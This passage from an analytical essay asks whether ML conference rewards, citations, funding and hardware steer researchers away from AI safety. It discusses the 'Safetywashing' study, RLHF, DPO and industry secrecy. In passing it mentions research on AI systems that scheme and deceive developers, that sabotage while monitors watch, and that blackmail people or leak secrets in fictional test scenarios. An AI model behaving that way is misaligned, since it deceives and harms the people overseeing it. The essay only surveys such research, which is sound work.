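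The institution behind a paper is a more serious problem for the comparison. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. A topic popular at rich institutions will therefore have a high citation average whatever its merits. The mix of countries already favours safety, since American organisations contributed to 21% of safety articles but 14% of AI articles, and American articles get more citations than most.

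Safety's citation lead shrinks when the comparison is limited to one country or institution. Worldwide, in the release covering 2018 to 2023, safety articles had 75% more citations than AI articles. Within the United States, in the newer data, they had 42% more. At Tsinghua University in Beijing the lead is just 8%, with 56.5 citations per safety article and 52.4 per AI article. Among large companies, safety articles do better than other AI articles at Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba, slightly worse at Microsoft and IBM, and much worse at Meta (70.5 against 112.2) and Nvidia (61.2 against 102.7). Some of these averages rest on only about a hundred articles, so a few highly cited papers could change them.

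Even within one university, the people who work on safety may differ from their colleagues. If strong, well-connected researchers happened to find safety interesting, their safety papers would do well, but so would anything else they wrote. Comparing safety and capability papers by the same authors from the same year would remove most of this effect.

ETO's definition of safety research is also less likely to include articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value. If routine benchmark papers get few citations, leaving them out of the safety group but not the comparison group makes safety research look more highly cited by comparison.

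The classifier also makes mistakes. ETO's *Documentation* describes tests in which human readers judged that about 27% of the articles labelled as safety were not safety research, and two readers agreed with each other only 75% of the time. If the mislabelled articles had the ordinary 16 citations each, the true safety average would be about 32 instead of 28, so the measured average may well understate safety's lead. The error rate is probably higher across all AI research than in the test sample, which drew partly on safety-related conferences.

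### The next paper

Even if safety articles were still well ahead after all of these corrections, a student choosing a project would need to know how many citations one more safety paper would get, which can be far below the average. If a hundred safety papers average 28 citations and the next one gets 10, the average falls only to 27.8.

Returns to safety research could fall as more people work on the same subject. The first people to test whether chatbots can be tricked into giving dangerous advice had an easy and surprising result to report, and everyone who followed had to cite them. Researchers writing the two-hundredth paper on the subject have to find something new to add. The drop from 33 to 28 citations between ETO's first two releases is consistent with this explanation, particularly as the figure for all AI stayed at 16. The drop could also have occurred because a large batch of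 safety articles from 2023 had had little time to collect citations.

The formula for expected reward per month gives a rough value for a citation advantage. In the invented values used earlier, an acceptance was worth 100 points and a capability paper's citations 40. If points rise in proportion to citations, a safety paper's citations would be worth 70 points with a 75% advantage and about 57 with the American advantage of 42%. At equal acceptance rates, the larger advantage would let a safety project take 21% longer than a capability project before it became the worse choice, and the smaller one would let it take 12% longer. If the capability project took four months, the safety project could take about four and a half to five, so the six-month safety project in the earlier example would still be the worse choice.

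The citation evidence refutes a simple version of the complaint, that nobody notices safety papers. It doesn't show that safety research is better rewarded overall, because the citation advantage is modest after accounting for institutions and would disappear if safety projects took moderately longer than capability projects.

### What is missing from the count of accepted papers

The rise in safety's share of accepted papers has a different weakness. Safety papers could take up more of the programme because reviewers like them, or simply because researchers submit more of them. The acceptance rate for safety papers equals the overall acceptance rate multiplied by safety's share of accepted papers and divided by its share of submissions. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 27% of submissions in 2026, and safety's share of the accepted papers was 8.3%. The result then depends entirely on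 a number that the census doesn't have:

| If safety's share of submissions was | its acceptance rate was |
|---|---|
| 6% | 37% |
| 8.3% | 27% |
| 12% | 19% |

In the top row, either reviewers favour safety papers or safety papers are better than most. In the bottom row, a safety paper is about half as likely to be accepted as in the top row. All three rows are consistent with the same rise in accepted papers. Growth in submissions doesn't reliably show that acceptance is getting easier, either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* that ICLR submissions on datasets and benchmarks grew by 459% in two years while their acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points.

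Even if the whole rise came from more submissions, it would still weaken the claim that career rewards keep people out of safety research, because many people would be choosing it anyway. But they could be choosing it despite the rewards. Safety's share of accepted papers rose most sharply in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, after ChatGPT had given researchers a well-known system to test and the public a reason to ask whether it was safe. New tools and public worry could have drawn people in even if a safety paper remained the slower or riskier way to get a job.

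It should be possible to find the missing number for ICLR, at least. ICLR publishes its rejected and withdrawn submissions along with the accepted ones, so researchers could run a classifier like the one in the census on those too.

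## The argument that the system rewards the wrong kinds of safety research

Some safety researchers think that safety's share of accepted papers is rising while the most important safety problems get little attention. They think conferences reward safety work that looks like ordinary machine learning, with a new method, a benchmark and a better score than last year's. Slower work, such as conceptual arguments or studies of behaviour that nobody can yet measure well, ends up in reports, workshops and blog posts, which do less for an academic career.

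### Which safety topics get in

The 2026 census of accepted papers gives this view some support. It sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, of which these are the 14 that matter most here:

| Topic | Accepted papers, 2019 to 2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 12.3% |
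| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

(Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. Control research tries to stop a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can study them.)

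The six largest topics account for 89% of the papers. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems that deceive their developers could fairly complain that 34 papers on the subject in eight years is very few.

But the counts only partly fit the argument. If conferences simply accepted whatever is easy to score, we would expect more papers on control and fewer on interpretability. Interpretability is the largest topic, even though it has few agreed benchmarks and reviewers often have to judge whether an explanation is convincing. Control experiments produce clear numbers, such as how often a monitor catches a model's sabotage, yet control is one of the smallest topics.

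The newness of some topics probably explains more. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, while there were hardly any experiments on scheming until models were capable of deceiving people. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published one of the first papers on control at ICML only in 2024. The census also assigns each paper just one topic, which undercounts small topics. For example, a paper on detecting lies from a network's internals may count only as interpretability.

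Some of the missing work appears outside conferences. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios to see whether they would blackmail people or leak secrets, and released the results as a preprint. Other researchers now use those scenarios to test models. Releasing work this way suits people at companies and non-profits, whose jobs rarely depend on conference acceptances.

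Another possibility is that few people submit such work. If reviewers accepted scheming papers at the usual rate of about 27%, the 34 accepted papers came from roughly 126 submissions. At half that rate, there would have been about 250 submissions. The census doesn't include submission counts, so it can't show which case is correct.

### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety paper with a better number may also owe that number to a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. Safetywashing is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked in four steps:

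1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects like mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is *w*1 × *z*1 + *w*2 × *z*2 + … + *w*12 × *z*12, where each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight.
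3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
4. They repeated the third step with the amount of computing power used in training instead of the capability score, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

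The single capability score captured 71% of the variation between the chat models. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the team called anything below 0.4 low. Some of the results were:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
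| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| GCG | Refuses harmful requests that carry an optimised string of text | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
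| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and the results for computing power were similar. A team could improve its score on TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, and a reviewer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the gain came from safety research or from the model's size. The large negative correlation for WMDP is less surprising given that a model does well on that test by getting the questions wrong.

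Two measures of the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is so closely correlated with accuracy because it adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better, so ranking them by Brier score would wrongly suggest that the first is better calibrated.

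Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing methods on a single model, and many do. Ren and colleagues think such norms weaken once a benchmark becomes popular. Early research on image corruption, for example, used measures that adjusted for capability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. They also blame grant applications, company publicity and a habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. These explanations are plausible, but the study measured only benchmarks, so it provides no evidence of how common each one is.

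Ren and colleagues published the study in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS. A main conference was therefore willing to accept harsh criticism of how the field measures safety, at least when it came with plenty of measurements.

### How well the criticism holds up

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study for a web forum, argued that researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. One reader replied that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with a lot of safety training. One of the study's authors largely agreed, writing that the correlations depend on the models chosen and may not persist, but are a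 practical place to start.

Another reader pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of the gain. If every model scores between 70% and 72% on a safety test, a company has little improvement to advertise, even if the correlation is perfect.

The sample is also small. If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 26 unrelated models would still show a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, more than a tenth of the time. Several of these models came from the same family, which makes the estimates less reliable still. So the strong correlations are fairly reliable, but the true values of the weak ones could easily be zero.

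I think the study is more damaging to comparisons between models, like those companies publish, than to the typical academic paper. If a student trains one model in two ways, and the second version gives fewer false answers with no gain in general capability, that is progress on safety even if the test is TruthfulQA.

Scores on later safety benchmarks have mostly tracked capability less closely. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, or whether a model says what it believes, from accuracy. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. An exception is *LPS-Bench* (2026), where agents that were better at following instructions also tended to behave more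 safely on long computer tasks. That benchmark leaves out tasks the agent failed to carry out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and reports early signs in several that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave unprompted.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) shows the same pattern in recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models tested, but it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points less capable.

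*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation between capability and safety varies widely from test to test. Capability was measured with two tests of academic knowledge. Among the 20 or so models in the first sample, more capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and resisted jailbreaks about as well as less capable ones (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34, but both changes could be due to chance.

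Their results for R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, also depended on the scoring rule. The correlation with one of the knowledge tests was 0.71 if the score counted both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 if it counted only the safe ones. The safe-only correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so correlations from small samples deserve little trust.

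Wang and colleagues also found that equally capable models from different developers differed in safety. The developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half in resisting jailbreaks. This doesn't show what caused the differences, but deliberate safety work is a plausible cause. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than would be expected from general gains in capability.

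The complaint that safety benchmarks really measure capability was fair for many older benchmarks but is less fair for newer ones. To do well on a newer benchmark, a researcher usually has to do more than use a bigger model. The benchmark may still be a crude measure of safety. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of 210 safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate without accounting for how severe the failures are, so ten rude answers can lower a model's score as much as ten recipes for a poison.

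### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had earlier made a related argument with Thomas Woodside in the essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks and Woodside like the way machine-learning researchers work and want safety researchers to copy it. But they worry about capabilities externalities, which are gains in general capability that are a side effect of safety research. If a safety project also brings dangerous systems closer, it may do more harm than good.

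Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety. One project raises capability by 10 points, and safety rises by 5 as usual. Another raises safety by 5 points without changing capability. Both papers can report the same gain in safety, but only the second project made models safer than others of equal capability. The first paper can also report a gain in capability, which will interest more reviewers and employers. If Hendrycks and Woodside are right, the reward system therefore favours the first project, even though the second is better safety research.

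Hendrycks and Woodside give an example from anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image models that classify ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. But if the trend continued, even a perfect classifier would reach only about 88% on the usual measure of anomaly detection, so researchers also need methods that improve detection directly. Hendrycks and Woodside want safety researchers to always measure how their work affects capability and to choose topics where the effect is small, such as adversarial robustness.

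The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. Hendrycks and Woodside object that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on their preferences makes it more capable as well as better behaved. The high correlation for MT-Bench fits this objection. RLHF is also close to the centre of the alignment-training category, the second largest in the census.

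Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano argues that researchers have to solve the simple problems before they can make a convincing case about the hard ones. Nobody could study how training on human judgements fails until somebody had made it work. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use the same techniques. Christiano expects the most useful safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous, because weaker ones don't show the failures that matter.

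Much of the argument in the comments was about ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release. One critic credited most of this success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought a free, convenient chat window mattered more, and that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well. OpenAI had trained one model by imitation and its successor with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference modest, while another commenter found the earlier model's conversation unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so the difference between the models may not be due to RLHF alone.

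The two sides ended up closer than they began, though all of their numbers are guesses. The critic put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano then estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic replied that the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as most AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI.

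A formula that Christiano has suggested elsewhere helps clarify their disagreement. In it, a project's value is *S* − *X* × *T*, where *S* is the progress on safety, *T* is how much the project speeds up AI, and *X* is how bad a unit of speed-up is. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of speed-up is better than one with 1 unit of safety and no speed-up if 10 − *X* is more than 1, so if *X* is below 9. Christiano thinks that *X* is low enough for such trades to be worthwhile, and that *T* is usually tiny. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, Christiano would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1%. Defenders of the stricter rule reply that researchers in a competitive field will always find reasons to think their own side effects are small.

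I find Christiano's case for the early work on RLHF fairly persuasive, because that work made a lot of later safety research possible. The case is much weaker for a new paper that slightly improves a preference score. Christiano agrees that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work would help to fix, but a reviewer who is satisfied with a better score doesn't have to ask for that explanation.

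### Who reviews whom

The people best placed to ask such questions may seldom see each other's papers. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Safety includes misalignment and robustness, while ethics includes fairness, accountability and harm to people now. After excluding anyone with only one paper, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564, they found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

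The division between safety and ethics researchers is real but easy to exaggerate. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also stress how few people connect the two groups, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole network. Half of the 4,564 authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their records.

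Any conclusion about reviewers drawn from co-authorship is an inference. Conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise, which tends to follow the papers they have written. A safety paper will probably go to people who know safety or a neighbouring technical field, and seldom to someone from ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the two groups' standards of evidence as almost entirely separate, with safety researchers attacking a model to find its worst failures and ethics researchers auditing how a system treats people in use. A reviewer from the other group might ask for evidence that the authors never thought to collect, which could improve the paper or lead to its rejection.

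The effect could be worse for a small topic. Conferences normally bar people from reviewing a recent co-author's work. For a topic like scheming, with 34 accepted papers, that may rule out many of the people who know the subject. The paper would then go to reviewers from larger fields, who are used to papers that present a method and a better benchmark score. This would produce the bias that critics complain about even if no reviewer disliked safety research. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because ICLR publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names.

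## The argument that money and computing power set the direction, not conferences

Finding better reviewers for safety papers would change little if companies set the direction of AI research. On this view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build more capable models because they want to sell them, fear that a rival will get ahead, and can afford the chips. Their researchers get a salary whether or not a conference accepts a paper about the model.

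Money also limits which projects university researchers can choose. A project that needs more computing power than the laboratory can get has a *p* of zero in the formula for expected reward per month, no matter how much reviewers would have liked the result.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies do 90% of the work that makes the best models more capable, and universities do 10%. If conferences changed their rewards and a fifth of the university researchers moved to safety, capability work would fall by only 2%. The effect would be larger if the change also altered whom companies can hire or which ideas they can borrow, and most of the disagreement is about whether that would happen.

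### Who has the models, the people and the chips

Companies' share of AI research grew for two decades before ChatGPT:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America who went to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
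| How often industry, alone or with universities, led on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

By 2021 the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Canada's public computing service for researchers could meet only about 20% of the demand for graphics chips.

Newer figures show a sharp split between building models and writing papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citations. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. Yet companies produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while universities produced 68.1%. (The 11.5% covers publications of every kind, so it doesn't mean that industry's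 share has fallen from the 38% in the table.)

The gap in computing power is probably still growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing fourfold each year. At that rate, even if a university doubled its spending every year, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to the university's would grow eightfold in three years.

The trend in jobs is less clear. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and according to the same *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the additional graduates took jobs in academia, not industry. So the figure of almost 70% may no longer hold for new PhDs. If more of them stay at universities, conference rewards will affect more of the field's researchers, but not those with access to the most chips.

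### Building models without publishing papers

Companies increasingly don't publish their frontier work, which suggests that they don't do it for the sake of publications. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. According to Slashdot, the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

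Other companies also disclose little. In Stanford HAI's data, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Industry's contribution to each year's 100 most cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 publications, so the industry count must leave out some papers that companies wrote with others, and the real decline may be smaller.

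John Ioannidis, who studies how science works, and colleagues looked at 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above $1 billion. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces a news report on the results. More than half of the companies had never had an employee as first or last author of a paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. The team didn't count blog posts and technical reports, which many companies now prefer because they are faster.

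Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI, explains in the same report that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer, but competitors built products on it anyway.

The secrecy can extend to safety work by outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Even a conference that wanted to reward such evaluations could not accept a paper that the evaluator was not allowed to submit.

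All this is good evidence that companies don't need acceptances or citations as a reason to build more capable models. It is weaker evidence about individual employees, some of whom may still want to publish. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was trying to persuade researchers to publish openly instead of working for large technology companies.

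### What companies do publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of safety research at companies and universities. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. This category covered technical and policy work that reduces harm from AI or makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release.

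The team gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so OpenAI would get half a paper and half the citations if two of four authors worked there. Across all generative AI research, the results were:

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
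| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Companies' papers were also far more likely to be among the most cited 1%, even after the team accounted for topic. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The data left out the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's total further.

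These averages suggest that money affects how research is rewarded. If industry papers attract more citations, a student who wants to be cited has a reason to work on whatever the companies are working on. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers are more insular in what they cite and favour recent work, which would help topics popular with companies stay popular. The averages don't show that companies do better research, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish a small selection of their work, and people read it partly to find out how famous products work.

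Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but commercial pressure could still be keeping people away from safety research. Customers want reliable models, so some safety research helps to sell the product. Companies may also be more willing to publish safety work than work that would help a competitor. If a company ran 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects, and published 40 of the capability projects and all of the safety projects, safety would be 10% of its research but 20% of its papers.

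*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which tracks three companies over time, has the same problem. It used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, though the fall may only mean that Anthropic now has more products to write about. Comparing the levels at the three companies would also be a mistake, because blog posts on a company's front page differ from entries in a list of papers.

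Strauss and colleagues are more worried about which safety topics companies choose. The companies' most cited safety research was on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. Companies hold the records of how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits. The team blames the gaps on commercial incentives and the influence of a philosophy concerned with human extinction. If the second explanation is right, researchers' beliefs also shape the field, independently of money and conferences.

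### The hardware lottery

Computing power can affect which ideas succeed even without a commercial motive. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks took decades to win wide acceptance. Training one mostly involves multiplying big grids of numbers. Ordinary processors of the time were poorly suited to this because they handled instructions in sequence and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Graphics chips, designed for video games, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year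 later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

The lottery can also influence reviewers without their knowing it. Hooker describes capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses in standard image-recognition networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most machine-learning researchers use. A student who tests one on those chips will need more time for each experiment and may have to use a smaller model. A reviewer can then fairly reject the paper for its weak results, even though they are partly due to the chip.

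Researchers can't easily solve this by making a different chip. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the worry to current language models. Chips optimised for transformers could lead people to neglect text diffusion, another way to generate text, even if it would be better in the long run.

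*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available and so helping to create a market for them. That is possible, but several teams built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and the projects failed for lack of buyers. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

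The hardware lottery doesn't inherently favour capability research, because most interpretability research and most attacks on chatbots run on the same chips as other AI research. Safety would suffer if the designs that are easiest to inspect or control turned out to run slowly on those chips. Cheap hardware can also weaken the advantage of money. For example, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for gamers to train the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

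### How university research gets into products

People who think conferences matter reply that companies depend on universities for people and ideas. Doctoral students learn to do research by writing conference papers, and employers use those papers to decide whom to hire. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. A student who spends five years improving benchmark scores will probably arrive at a company with the skills to do more of it. Conference rewards could therefore affect company research years later, even if the company ignores them.

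Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) followed the same path. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and three colleagues at Stanford posted the paper online in May 2023 and presented it at NeurIPS that December, where it was a runner-up for the main award. They wanted a simpler way to do RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT. DPO doesn't need the second model that RLHF uses to score answers, or the trial and error of training against those scores.

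It works because of a mathematical shortcut. RLHF usually penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For the best possible model under that penalty, the score of an answer *y* is

score(*y*) = β × log(*new*(*y*) / *old*(*y*)) + *C*

where *old*(*y*) and *new*(*y*) are the probabilities of the answer before and after training, and *C* depends only on the question. Someone choosing between two answers to the same question cares only about the difference between their scores, so *C* cancels out. If *d* is that difference, the standard model of human choice gives the probability of preferring the first answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

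Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the answer people preferred and halved the probability of the one they rejected. Then *d* is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and the predicted chance of the preferred answer winning is 53%. DPO adjusts the model directly to raise this chance across thousands of human comparisons.

The largest model in the Stanford experiments had about 6 billion parameters. In a test of summarising forum posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual method.

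Companies adopted DPO quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used it for its Zephyr chatbot in October 2023, and the French company Mistral used it for a version of Mixtral released in the week of the conference. In 2024 Meta used DPO to train Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers also tried the more usual kind of reinforcement learning, but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. By the end of that year OpenAI was offering DPO to customers for customising its models. Mitchell later joined OpenAI, and Sharma joined Google DeepMind.

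So a university team with modest computing power changed how several companies trained their products. But money was involved throughout. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had developed the method that DPO simplifies, and the human comparisons in the Stanford experiments came from OpenAI and Anthropic. DPO also appealed to companies partly because it needed little computing time on the chips they had. The conference's role is uncertain, because the paper was online months before the meeting and Hugging Face started using DPO without waiting for it. The Stanford team may have chosen the project with NeurIPS in mind, or may have done the same work without it.

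DPO also shows why influence on companies isn't necessarily good for safety. Developers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or just to give answers that people like better. If conferences reward methods like DPO, they can change what companies do without moving the field from capability research to safety.

### Evidence that would separate money from rewards

If conference rewards steer the field, changing them should change what people study even when funding stays the same. If money does, changing funding or computing power should have this effect even when the rewards stay the same.

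Researchers could use public computing services to test whether money and computing power affect what people study. When a service like Canada's has to turn down most requests, some applicants narrowly get computing time and others narrowly miss it. Both groups face the same incentives from conferences, so a later difference in their topics would probably come from the computing power.

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks, which gave researchers a new way to publish such work there. The change could be used to test whether conference rewards affect what people study, by comparing the topics of NeurIPS researchers before and after the track opened with those of researchers who mainly publish elsewhere. The comparison would be most reliable for the period before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because after that companies and funders had their own reasons to want better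 tests of language models.

Google DeepMind's embargo is a rougher natural experiment in the opposite direction, since it made publishing harder at a company with plenty of computing power. If publication had been an important reason to work on capabilities, some researchers should have left or moved to topics they could still publish. Industry's continued dominance of notable models suggests that any loss of capability researchers was small, but rising investment could have hidden it. Counting the company's papers wouldn't show whether researchers changed topics, because withholding capability papers raises the share of safety papers even if nobody moves. A better test would track individual researchers whose work fell under the embargo and compare them with colleagues who remained free to publish.

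## Whether reviewers score capability results more highly

Little in conferences' written review criteria suggests that reviewers should prefer capability results. Acceptance rates differ between topics, sometimes by a lot, but the studies that measure them don't compare safety research with capability research. Reviewers also disagree so much about individual papers that luck plays a large part in many decisions.

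### What the review forms ask

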